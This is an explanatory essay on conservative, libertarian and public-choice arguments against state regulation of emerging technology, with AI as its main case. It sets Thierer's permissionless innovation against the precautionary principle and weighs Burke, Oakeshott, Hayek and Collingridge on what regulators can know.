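# Conservative and Sceptical Arguments Against State Regulation of Emerging Technology

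## What do sceptics of technology regulation claim?

Scepticism about technology regulation is the view that governments should hesitate before restricting new inventions, because the restrictions can easily do more harm than the inventions would have done. It draws on conservative political thought since the eighteenth century, twentieth-century free-market economics and, more recently, the work of libertarian think tanks in Washington. Very few sceptics want no law at all. They are usually content for the courts to deal with fraud committed with a new machine, for example, because it is still fraud. They dispute how much further a government should go and how early it should start. Their opponents reply that some technologies could do such large or lasting damage that waiting for the evidence would be reckless.

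### The forms that intervention takes

The most restrictive tool is licensing, which requires government permission before a product or service is developed or released. In most cities, for example, taxi drivers need a licence before carrying passengers. Mandatory tests require a product to meet standards set by someone other than its owner or maker, as when older cars in Britain must pass a yearly roadworthiness test to stay on the road. Disclosure rules let a firm sell a product but require it to provide certain information, such as the list of ingredients on a packet of biscuits. Liability allows people to seek compensation through the courts, so someone who falls from a badly made ladder can sue the manufacturer. Officials can also put pressure on firms without a formal rule, as when a minister telephones supermarkets and asks them to hold down the price of milk.

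Ex ante regulation sets rules that a firm must meet before it builds or releases a product, such as licences and tests before sale. Ex post regulation, which includes liability suits, fines and recalls, applies after harm or misconduct. Informal pressure, such as a telephone call from an official, fits neither category well, and a firm cannot read it in advance or appeal against it.

The difference between disclosure and testing already matters in AI policy. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of the organisation Fathom welcomed state laws that make AI developers publish their safety plans, but complained that such laws leave the developers "grading their own homework". The writer also wanted an independent "crash test" of the products.

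### Two defaults and the burden of proof

Before choosing how to regulate a new product, a government has to decide what happens to it while nobody knows whether it is dangerous. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this the "permission question" in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). Under permissionless innovation, people may by default try new technology without prior approval and deal with problems as they appear. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

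Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone over a town, and there are no good figures on how often the drones will fall. Under permissionless innovation, the drones can fly unless a resident who objects shows that they are dangerous, while under the precautionary principle they stay on the ground until the company shows that they are safe enough. With ten years of accident statistics, the two principles would mostly lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new technology, because whoever bears the burden of proof then tends to lose.

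In January 1998, environmentalists and scientists wrote in the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), that existing regulation had failed to protect human health and the environment. They argued that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Until then, the public had typically had to prove that an activity was dangerous, according to a paper on the principle from California's environmental protection agency (CalEPA, 2016).

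Thierer describes the precautionary principle as stricter than it is in the Wingspread text. He says it holds back innovations until their developers can prove they will cause no harm of any kind. The Wingspread participants called for precaution where an activity "raises threats of harm" and for an open examination of the alternatives, including inaction. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, dismiss the strictest form of the principle as "simply bad policy" but note that the European Union endorses a milder one that considers the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate.

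### Thierer's position and its exception

Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University and now works at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wants "innovation allowed" to be the starting point of any debate about technology policy, mainly because people learn by trying things. He takes this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that requiring people to know the result before they act would prevent all action, and that the old hazards new inventions might have removed would remain.

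Sceptics often use driverless cars as an example. *Counterpoint*, an opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, notes that about 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016 and cites a Mercatus model in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths. The estimate depends on the assumption that driverless cars will prove much safer than human drivers, which a cautious regulator would ask the makers to show. But it illustrates a harm of delay that is easy to miss, because no one can name the people a delayed product would have saved.

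Inventors are still subject to the law under permissionless innovation. The same article lists product-defect law, contract law and class actions among the remedies that already apply to faulty algorithms. Thierer also accepts that families and firms may choose to be cautious, but he objects to officials imposing caution on everyone.

He also insists that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". He cites government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas as cases where a precautionary rule might make sense. A table in the book lists five features of a harm that could justify precaution: highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial generally do not qualify. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he repeated the five features, joining them with "and" rather than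 "or".

Thierer joins his five conditions with "and". If all five must hold, a harm that would be irreversible and catastrophic but is unlikely or some years off fails the test. He is inconsistent about this, because the sentence that introduces the table leaves out probability. He also asks for a benefit-cost analysis in each case, which can contradict the checklist. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected cost (the probability multiplied by the loss) of $10 billion, enough to justify a lot of prevention. The table pairs each condition with its opposite but gives no rule for a harm that meets some conditions and not others.

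Winter and Bullock pursue this point using the example of nuclear weapons. They think the libertarian complaint that nuclear power is overregulated has held up well, but that nobody could seriously defend a free market in nuclear bombs. If AI came to have military uses on a similar scale, a wholly hands-off policy would be no more practical. They add that support for such a policy usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become so powerful. If they are right, much of this dispute is about the future of AI and little of it is about principle, since Thierer already accepts that bazookas fall outside his case against regulation.

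So far he has used the exception sparingly. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman for the R Street Institute, attacks a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and create a federal department to control it. But he has also advised that any national framework should include a standing working group, led by two federal standards bodies, to settle conflicts between federal and state AI policy, according to the institute's *Testimony in Review*.

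### Market failure, government failure and nirvana

A standard economic argument for state involvement is market failure, which occurs when free exchange allocates resources badly, so that some people could gain without anyone else losing. With technology, the usual cause is an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, as when a factory's waste pollutes the drinking water of a village downstream. Winter and Bullock classify the gravest risks of AI as externalities because competition pushes companies to move quickly and spend too little on safety, while the harm would fall on the public at large.

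Sceptics respond that intervention can do people more harm than the problem that prompted it, which they call government failure. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) takes an example from a textbook by Joseph Stiglitz, an economist who often favours intervention. Most of the money from American rice subsidies went to rich farmers. Stiglitz wrote that paying each farmer a fixed sum would have been more efficient but politically awkward, because the public would have seen who was getting the money.

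Sceptics argue that showing a market has failed does not show that government would do better, because governments can fail too. Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that economists should compare real markets with real governments. He was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention and had concluded that government or some other non-profit body should finance research. Demsetz called Arrow's reasoning the "nirvana approach" because it compared an existing market with an ideal, then gave the job to government without examining how well government performed. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other without seeing them skate.

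Demsetz found three fallacies in the nirvana approach. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is the failure to look at the alternative. The "free lunch" fallacy treats every gap in a market as waste, even where filling it would cost more than it is worth. Miners, for example, leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and this is not considered inefficient. The "people could be different" fallacy condemns an arrangement because the people in it are timid or careless, although officials can have the same failings. Demsetz thought a better postal service was possible and promising, but that politicians held back from it because they feared losing office if postal workers lost their jobs.

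Sceptics, too, have to compare a real licensing office, with its delays and lobbyists, with a real market, with its frauds and spills, and either may turn out better. Demsetz accepted this, but his followers do not always apply it. Arrow had complained that markets lacked certain contracts for shifting risk, and Demsetz replied by supposing that such contracts cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute treats this supposition as a finding and calls the absence of the contracts a market success. If the absence of a market always proved that the missing thing was not worth having, no market could ever fail, and there would be no reason to compare markets with regulation.

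### Three kinds of sceptic

Commentators often lump the sceptics together, though they disagree about a good deal, including whether change is welcome.

Traditional conservatives think change needs a defence. O'Hara's *Conservatism* defines their outlook as one that treats change as a problem and values stability, tradition and order. They rely on what they regard as experience, and Hamilton's (2025) encyclopedia entry, also titled *Conservatism*, describes their charge that liberals and socialists both exaggerate the power of theoretical reason. Conservatives most fear that someone with a theory, whether a regulator or an inventor, will break an institution that nobody knows how to rebuild.

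Classical liberals and libertarians fear coercion. Classical liberals want a limited state that acts through general rules, while stricter libertarians would leave it little beyond police, courts and defence. Both claim the economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished his views from conservatism in *Why I am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*. He granted that conservative thinkers had understood how language, law and morals grow without a designer, and that there was a strong case against changing institutions and policy too fast. But he wrote that conservatives will use government power to prevent change, and care less about how much power the state has than about who holds it. For Hayek, "the chief evil is unlimited government", whoever runs it. He thought a liberal should let change run its course even when no one can predict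 where it will lead.

This description comes from a rival, and many conservatives would not recognise themselves in it. Still, conservatives and libertarians do disagree about technology policy. A traditional conservative may well want the state to ban human cloning, while a strict libertarian may not. Thierer concedes that the case for prudence is easier to make for cloning, because it raises the question of what it means to be human.

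Public choice is the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own aims. Public-choice economists fear most that well-organised interests will use a public power for private ends. They have no particular view of change, and since public choice is more a method than a creed, one of them could support a regulation whose incentives looked sound.

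### Four claims

The arguments of all these groups against regulating technology reduce to four claims.

Some sceptics argue that long-standing laws and customs reflect more experience than any reformer can put into words, so governments should change them slowly and in small steps. They usually cite Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman.

Sceptics take their claim about knowledge from Hayek. His "knowledge problem" is that the information needed to direct an economy is scattered among millions of people, and no single authority can gather it. Regulating a young technology is harder still, because much of the information does not exist yet.

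Sceptics argue that even a well-informed regulator will face pressure from the firms it regulates. Some firms may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and Thierer reports the accusation that AI companies want such a "regulatory moat".

Sceptics claim that any tool for controlling a technology is also a tool for controlling people, and that it will one day pass to officials its designers would not have chosen. Londono (2026) applies this argument to AI in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit the leading AI companies, while the government's own power to punish those companies has few clear limits, and that this puts free expression at risk.

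These claims don't depend on each other. If governments hired better engineers and ran better tests, the claim about knowledge would weaken, but the claim about power would not. It might even grow stronger, because a competent state can do more damage with a bad law than an incompetent state can.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes from month to month. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or trillions of dollars, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. These risks are the hardest test of the sceptical case, which relies on learning from mistakes and compensating victims, because there may be no survivors to learn from a disaster and those responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. Yet to stop every dangerous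 model in advance, a government would need the foresight that sceptics most doubt it has and the powers they are least willing to give it.

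## Does Burkean conservatism count against the regulator or the inventor?

Sceptics of AI regulation now cite Edmund Burke against ambitious new laws, while other conservatives cite him against the companies those laws would restrain. Both can quote him fairly, because he distrusted sudden change whoever was making it.

### Burke's argument

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) is written as a letter to a young Frenchman who had asked for his opinion of events in Paris. Burke, a member of the British Parliament, thought the revolutionaries were trying to rebuild a country from theory.

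1. Society is so complicated, and the effects of a change can take so long to appear, that nobody can work out from first principles how a reform will end. Some schemes start well and finish badly, and others do the opposite.
2. Governing therefore takes more experience than anyone can gain in one lifetime.
3. Institutions that have lasted a long time store this experience, because each generation has mended some of the faults it found. Burke called the store "the general bank and capital of nations" and thought each person's "private stock of reason" small beside it.
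4. Nobody can recover all the reasons behind an old institution. A reformer who cannot see the use of one has not shown that it is useless.
5. People can destroy an institution much faster than they can build another.
6. Reformers should therefore keep the useful parts, change a little at a time, and watch the result of each change before making the next.

Burke thought a state that could not change could not survive. But he considered it much harder to improve an institution while preserving it than to knock it down. He criticised a plan to divide France into 81 square departments, each eighteen leagues across, which he said required no more talent than a land surveyor has. The old boundaries were irregular and sometimes awkward, but people had found ways to cope with them. The squares would create problems that nobody was used to.

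The third step is the easiest to attack. An institution may last because it works, or because it suits people strong enough to defend it, as slavery did for centuries. Burke's answer was to judge old institutions by their effects, and to presume in their favour if the people living under them are happy and prosperous. But whoever makes that judgement has to rely on the same small stock of reason.

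Later history also counts against Burke's example of the departments. France created 83 of them in 1790, with borders less regular than those in the plan he mocked, and most of them still exist. A scheme that officials drew on a map has become a familiar arrangement that a Burkean might now defend.

### Recipes, losses and fences

The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott developed Burke's distrust of theory in the 1940s and 1950s. His essay "Rationalism in Politics" distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they learn only by doing. VoegelinView's *Disposition Not Ideology* explains this with Oakeshott's example of a cookbook. A recipe helps a beginner, but it summarizes what cooks already know how to do. The "rationalist" in politics mistakes the recipe for the real knowledge and the cook's habits for a poor copy of it.

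In his lecture "On Being Conservative" (1956), Oakeshott turned the distrust into something closer to a decision rule. He argued, in a passage that Malcolm Pollack reproduces in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd*, that every innovation changes more than the innovator intended. Some loss is certain, the gain is only possible, and the people who lose are often different from the people who gain. He therefore put the burden of proof on the innovator. He preferred small changes that correct a specific defect, with pauses between them so that people could see what had happened.

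The rule weighs too heavily against change in one respect, because leaving things alone can also make a loss certain. If a disease kills a thousand people a year, a thousand people will die during a year's delay to a vaccine. Oakeshott could reply that a vaccine corrects a specific defect and so passes his test, but he would then have to count the losses from waiting as well as those from change.

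G. K. Chesterton, the English essayist, put the fourth of Burke's steps into a parable in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first can explain why the fence is there. People now call this principle "Chesterton's fence". It still allows someone to pull the fence down after learning that it was built to hold cattle and that the cattle have gone.

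### The case against the regulator

Suppose a legislature passes one act to govern AI in hospitals, banks, schools and toys, with a single definition of AI, a short list of risk classes and a new agency to apply them. The legislature has to decide how all these fields should use AI when most of them have hardly begun to use it. To a Burkean this looks a lot like the 81 squares. Hayek's argument that knowledge is dispersed leads to a similar worry.

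Common law, the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases, is much closer to what Burke recommended. He called jurisprudence "the collected reason of ages", and VoegelinView traces Oakeshott's idea of politics as small adjustments partly to the English common law. A judge settles a real dispute on evidence from both sides and need not decide what to do about a whole technology. Later judges can distinguish or narrow a poor decision.

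In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), for example, a man was hurt when a wooden wheel on his new car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and the manufacturer said it owed him nothing because it had no contract with him. New York's highest court held the manufacturer responsible for carelessness anyway. It did so by extending a line of cases that had begun in 1852 with a mislabelled bottle of poison, so it did not need a separate theory for cars.

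This method also took 64 years to get from the bottle case to the wheel case, and someone had to be hurt at each stage. The argument against a comprehensive statute does not justify leaving everything to judges. A short act that bans one practice after it has caused harm would satisfy most of Oakeshott's conditions, and Burke himself was a legislator for almost thirty years.

A sceptic also can't use Chesterton's fence only against new rules, because old regulations are fences too. Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show that new medicines are safe before selling them. Anyone who wants to abolish that requirement is a reformer, and has to explain what it was for and what would serve that purpose instead.

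Oakeshott's account of government gives the sceptic better support. In a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), he describes governing as a limited activity and "not the management of an enterprise". The state keeps the peace among people pursuing their own projects and provides redress when one injures another. Oakeshott compared the ruler to an umpire, who applies the rules but does not play. He also thought a conservative government should avoid legislating for hypothetical situations.

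Michael Oakeshott thought it consistent to be conservative about government and "radical in respect of almost every other activity", as Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024) notes. On this view, an inventor's recklessness alone gives the state no reason to intervene. But the state, like an umpire, has to act when one person injures another, so the case for regulating a new technology depends largely on whether it harms only those who choose it.

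### The case against the inventor

In *Society is Not Software* (2026), Brad Littlejohn recalls hearing a senior official in American AI policy argue that governments should let AI spread, see what goes wrong and then pass laws against particular harms, such as chatbots that coach people towards suicide. The official called this "epistemic humility", or modesty about what one knows, and considered it a kind of Burkean conservatism. Littlejohn, a conservative who works on children's safety online, thinks the official gets Burke "nearly backward".

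Littlejohn argues that the official mistakenly thinks of society as software. A software company can correct an error overnight by sending out a patch, but a builder who finds a crack in the foundations may have to rebuild the house. People who have spent their careers with software may expect society to be as easy to repair. Littlejohn replies that a new technology soon changes the society around it, so nobody can simply remove it.

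Littlejohn also disagrees about who is being humble. Existing customs hold much evidence about human nature, and for Burke the person who wants to change them must make the case. The official had asked who could have known that giving children social media at school would turn out badly. Littlejohn replies, "Who indeed?", and plainly thinks that many people outside the technology industry could have told the official.

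Schools and workplaces have many practices whose purpose is easy to miss. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that pupils practise putting their thoughts in order, and a pupil who has a program write it misses that exercise. Junior lawyers check contracts for years, which is dull and expensive, but it may also be how they become competent senior lawyers. A firm that gives this work to AI could save money immediately but be short of experienced staff ten years later.

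A new product can end a custom without a parliamentary vote or anyone deciding that it should end, whereas a revolutionary assembly at least announces that it is abolishing something. If Burke was right that institutions contain knowledge nobody has written down, an inventor is as likely as a legislator to destroy that knowledge by accident.

Burke still supports the official more than Littlejohn allows. Burke wrote that governing, "like every other experimental science", cannot be learned from first principles. He recommended proceeding step by step, using the success or failure of each step to help choose the next, with hidden evils "provided for as they arise". This is close to the official's advice to wait, learn and adapt.

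But Burke described "slow but well-sustained progress", and he thought a reform might properly take many years. A school follows his method when it tries an AI tutor with one class and waits for the exam results. Releasing the tutor to a hundred million children in a month departs from that method, even if the company watches the results as carefully as the school does, because the company will have taken several more steps before it learns anything from the first.

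### Can people undo what they have adopted?

Sceptics have a good reply to Littlejohn. A law applies to everyone in the country at once, and the state punishes people who disobey it. Technology usually spreads through separate decisions that people can reverse. If two of a town's ten schools buy AI tutors, the other eight can watch what happens, and the first two can cancel their subscriptions. If the state forbids the tutors or makes them compulsory in all ten, nobody can compare schools that use them with schools that don't.

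On this account, adopting a technology is much closer to Burke's gradual reform than passing legislation is, and it depends less on any one person's wisdom. However, the reply assumes that people who dislike the technology can do without it.

That assumption is doubtful for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy. Littlejohn gives the example of the telephone. Its first owners had hardly anyone to ring, but each new subscriber made it more useful to the rest. Businesses then reorganised around it, and people who had never wanted a telephone came to need one. Nobody forced them to buy it, but going without one became harder every year.

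Parents have the same difficulty with phones and social media. A mother may prefer that no child in her son's class has TikTok than that every child does. But if all his friends use it, keeping him off it will leave him out of their conversations, so she gives in. Every parent in the class may be giving in for the same reason, so the families could be unable to quit the app one at a time even if they would all be better off without it.

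School phone bans show that people can go back after adopting a technology, though in this case it took about a decade and required a rule. Littlejohn reports that many parents have fought the bans because they now expect to reach their children during the school day. His evidence consists mostly of examples like this one, and he has chosen technologies that were hard to give up. Many others, such as 3D television, disappeared without state intervention.

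Laws can be hard to undo as well. Littlejohn points out that the American founders made legislation slow on purpose, and concludes that lawmakers should not add to the delay by waiting. But the same slowness may keep a bad law in place for years. National prohibition of alcohol lasted from 1920 to 1933, although its harm was obvious well before the end.

Neither side can assume that laws are permanent and products are temporary, or the reverse. A legislature can put an expiry date in an act. A school can drop a homework program more easily than a bank can return to paper ledgers. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. A Burkean would have to ask in each case how quickly people could return to the old arrangement.

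### Burke and the East India Company

Some years before he wrote about France, Burke had to decide what to do about a powerful private business, the East India Company. It had begun as a group of London merchants trading in spices, but by the 1780s it ruled millions of people in India and had its own army. In 1783 a bill associated with the politician Charles James Fox proposed transferring the Company's management to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's defenders objected that this would violate the rights in its charter.

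Burke supported Fox's East India Bill. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, he contrasted the East India Company's charter, which created power and a monopoly, with Magna Carta, which limited power. He argued that anyone who rules other people holds that power in trust and has to answer for its use. Since Parliament had granted the Company its powers, he reasoned, it could take them away from directors who had abused them.

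He did not think that any abuse would do, and set four conditions for taking over the Company's affairs:

- The interests at stake had to be important.
- The abuse had to be great.
- It had to be habitual and not accidental.
- It had to be incurable while the Company kept its existing form.

Burke told the House that he was very reluctant to destroy an established institution of government based on a theory. By then he had spent years on parliamentary inquiries into India, and he believed the facts met all four conditions. The House of Lords rejected the bill that month. Burke later led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the Company, and the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

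The episode makes it hard to cite Burke in support of the view that only the state threatens liberty. He thought a private company could become a kind of government, and that Parliament should then control it. Littlejohn has a similar fear about the largest technology companies, whose chief executives, he says, can change national policy by calling the president.

But the speech gives much less support to ex ante regulation. Burke wanted to act after years of documented misrule by a company that was already governing a country with powers Parliament had given it. An AI company that has not yet harmed anyone might meet the first of his conditions, but it cannot meet the other three. His conditions would more readily allow Parliament to take over a company with a long record of abuse than to license a new one.

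Burke was far from a general supporter of economic controls. In "Thoughts and Details on Scarcity" (1795), reprinted in his *Miscellaneous Writings* (1999), he argued against government interference in wages and the grain trade during a food shortage. He seems to have seen no contradiction with his support for regulating the East India Company, since the Company ruled people and a farmer selling wheat did not.

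### Where the market liberal leaves the conservative

Hayek admired Burke but refused to count him as a conservative. He wrote that Burke remained an "Old Whig" to the end and would have shuddered to be called a Tory. Hayek shared Burke's caution about reforming institutions but disagreed with conservatives about every other kind of change.

Hayek complained that conservatives admire undesigned growth only when it is over. When new tools and habits start to develop as language and law once did, conservatives want an authority to keep the process orderly. He thought this inconsistent. The customs that conservatives now defend were once new, and a nervous official could have stopped many of them.

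Hayek was willing to let change run its course because he trusted society to adapt, "especially in the economic field". When a machine puts weavers out of work, they can learn something from wages and prices about where else they could go, however painful the move. Families have no such price signal when their children are losing the ability to concentrate, so Hayek's confidence is better founded for jobs and goods than for the schools and homes from which Littlejohn takes his examples.

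Hayek also thought most of the world needed a thorough removal of the obstacles to free growth, which a conservative may regard as one more grand scheme. Oakeshott made a similar complaint about Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), as VoegelinView notes. Oakeshott granted that "a plan to resist all planning" might be better than central planning, but thought it came from the same rationalist habit of mind. The complaint would also apply to permissionless innovation if its supporters treated it as a principle for every technology and every country.

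This old disagreement now divides the American right. Thierer and others believe that caution means restraining the state. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump's movement, takes the opposite view in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect families, wages and national security, and that delay in regulating social media allowed a few companies to entrench themselves. Others, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worry about both the state and the technology.

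The two camps are closer on policy than their language suggests. Thayer calls doing nothing a "very risky gamble", but he asks for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and rejects heavy-handed regulation. Littlejohn does not endorse a general licensing system either, because he thinks federal officials have no more inherited wisdom than AI researchers. Thayer and Littlejohn disagree with Thierer mainly about the burden of proof, which they place on the company.

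### How far Burke can take either side

A Burkean can settle some policy questions without deciding whether the regulator or the inventor is the greater revolutionary. Courts should apply existing law to new products, and a company that wants an exemption should have to explain why. Littlejohn accuses AI companies of seeking such exemptions. Where a specific harm has appeared, a narrow law is better than a complete code, and a trial in one state or school district is better than a national programme. These preferences count against both a government that wants to regulate all of AI in one act and a company that wants to put an untested product into every classroom by September.

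Burke's principles help less with a danger that has no precedent. Inherited experience contains nothing about it, and people can learn from gradual change only if they survive each step. Waiting for a clear defect before legislating may then be riskier than acting early, but acting early means relying on the kind of abstract theory that Burke distrusted.

Burke himself sometimes wanted the state to act quickly. If the French Revolution was a plague, he wrote in 1790, Britain should set up "the most severe quarantine" against it. Two years later he threw a dagger onto the floor of the House of Commons while speaking for a bill to control foreigners entering the country. He evidently believed that some dangers spread too quickly for gradual reform, but he left no rule for recognising them. A government that treats every new idea as dangerous can therefore quote him as easily as one that faces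 a real threat.

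## Can lawmakers know enough to regulate a technology that is still changing?

Hayek's "knowledge problem" is narrower than Burke's distrust of theory because it concerns economies rather than society as a whole. Hayek used it against governments that wanted to run whole economies, but sceptics now use it against AI laws.

### Hayek on what planners cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that nobody has all the knowledge needed to work out the best use of a society's resources. Knowledge of what people want and what is available to meet those wants is scattered among separate people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory. If one person had all of it, he wrote, finding the best use would be a matter of logic.

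Some of the knowledge regulators need is scientific, and Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to hold it. The rest is knowledge of particular circumstances. A shipper knows that a steamer will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. A ministry could use such facts only as statistics, which combine things that differ in place and quality. The decision may depend on those differences, and the figures arrive too late to act on. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

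This man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, and a can manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Makers of substitutes get more orders and adjust too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin without anyone ordering them to.

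In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that social scientists cannot predict economic outcomes from averages alone, because those outcomes depend on how people are connected as well as on what each person is like. He compared an economy to a ball game between evenly matched players. Somebody who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the score. A spectator without that knowledge can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect, but not who will win. Hayek called predictions about the kinds of events to expect "pattern predictions" and thought economists would have to make do with them.

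He also distrusted the appeal of numbers. He blamed the inflation of the time on economists' advice that governments keep up employment by keeping up total spending. He thought economists had trusted the link between spending and jobs because it was the one they could measure.

### From central planning to safety rules

Hayek was not arguing against safety rules in either work. In *The Road to Serfdom* he wrote that he was criticising only planning that replaces competition, and that competition was compatible with some regulation. He accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, provided the benefits exceeded the costs. Stricter libertarians criticise him for such concessions. Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls his support for free enterprise "lukewarm, at best". Makovi, in *The Freedom of the Prices*, finds more support for opponents of regulation in *The Road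 to Serfdom*, and argues that Hayek's idea of the rule of law is relevant to modern rules that dictate how firms must operate.

To turn Hayek's argument into one against safety rules, a sceptic has to add three premises.

1. The rule depends on knowledge that officials cannot get. A ban on arsenic in sweets needs only chemistry, which Hayek was willing to leave to experts. A ruling on which AI products people should have would need knowledge of millions of users.
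2. The market will supply what officials lack. A high price for tin discourages people from using it because they have to pay that price themselves. The price of a chatbot does not reflect the losses of a stranger whom a fraudster cheats with it, unless the courts make somebody pay.
3. A mistaken rule does more damage than a mistaken decision to leave the product alone. Ignorance alone does not show which of the two mistakes is worse.

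In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson defends the first premise with the example of driverless cars. He argues that to regulate them well, lawmakers would have to understand the limits of the cameras, radar and software. They would also have to know how much risk people in each town will accept, how much safety they would trade for convenience, and how the local roads and weather affect the cars. Dickinson notes that after at least a century of interest, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, and he asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI.

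A legislature can ban drunk driving without knowing how much wine people should ideally drink. Dickinson asks whether lawmakers know enough to maximise welfare, but no legal system could pass that test, including the judge-made law he prefers. Demsetz criticised the "nirvana approach" of comparing real institutions with an ideal, and his criticism applies here to a sceptic of regulation.

The knowledge problem is more serious for a government that wants to choose a technology's direction. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026) argues that neither federal nor state regulators know enough to determine what AI should become. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI* applies the point to proposals to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without making the economy much more productive. Officials cannot know whether a so-so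 technology will lead to a later one that creates jobs. An inspector who checks whether a model will help a novice make nerve gas has a much easier task, because the inspector does not have to decide what AI should become.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built businesses, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could easily have planned its streets to limit motor traffic, but it could hardly have foreseen smog and long commutes. By 1960 residents could see both, but most needed a car to get to work.

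Sceptics cite the first half of the dilemma because it suggests that early laws rest on guesses. Supporters of early regulation cite the second half, which Littlejohn's history of the telephone illustrates well. Dickinson quotes other legal scholars who describe lawmakers as choosing between "reckless action" and "paralysis".

The dilemma does not show which half matters more for a particular technology. Collingridge instead concluded that people will often be wrong, so they should prefer choices they can monitor and easily correct. This is a reason for a hospital not to depend wholly on one company's AI, and for a parliament not to pass an AI law without setting a date to review it.

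### Learning from errors

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* is mainly about this choice between predicting dangers and recovering from them. He objects to "trial without error", the demand that people know an action is safe before they try it, and his objection now appears regularly in arguments about AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* uses it against a Hawaii bill that would have required AI developers to offer "affirmative proof of safety".

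He called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. A town that expects floods can anticipate them by building a wall as high as the worst flood it predicts. It can also make itself more resilient by keeping boats, spare pumps, savings and trained crews, which will be useful if the water comes over the wall and may help in a fire too. Anticipation means spending money on particular dangers, many of which never arrive, and this leaves less for the ones nobody thought of. With AI, anticipation might mean proving before release that a model cannot help hackers, while resilience would include repairing hospital software and keeping good backups.

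Wildavsky thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. He was partly answering the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued, in writing about nuclear power, that trial and error is a reasonable way to learn only where the errors will be small and people will notice them quickly. Goodin's condition limits the argument for resilience, because an error that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it.

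John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay quoted at length in chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, that nobody foresaw the social effects of movable type, the steam engine or the internet. Historians, he adds, still cannot agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy. He argues that rulers who acted on their fears often suffered for it. Chinese emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430, when their ships were far larger than any in Europe, and Europeans then took over the trade. Governments dealt with the dangers of looms, cars and aeroplanes as they appeared, and Cochrane says there has "always been time to learn". A safety regulator in 1910, he writes, could not have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without putting an end to air travel.

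He is surely right about 1910. But learning this way meant waiting for accidents. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* reports that the industry installed warning systems only after pilots had crashed because they forgot to lower the landing gear. The industry later began trying to find hazards before they caused accidents, and regulators now approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. An early aeroplane could also kill only a few people at a time.

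One example in Cochrane's essay is harder to reconcile with his argument. He believes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the recent pandemic, and that gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was "the one needing regulating". Scientists still dispute the pandemic's origin, but if Cochrane is right, there was no time to learn before millions of people died.

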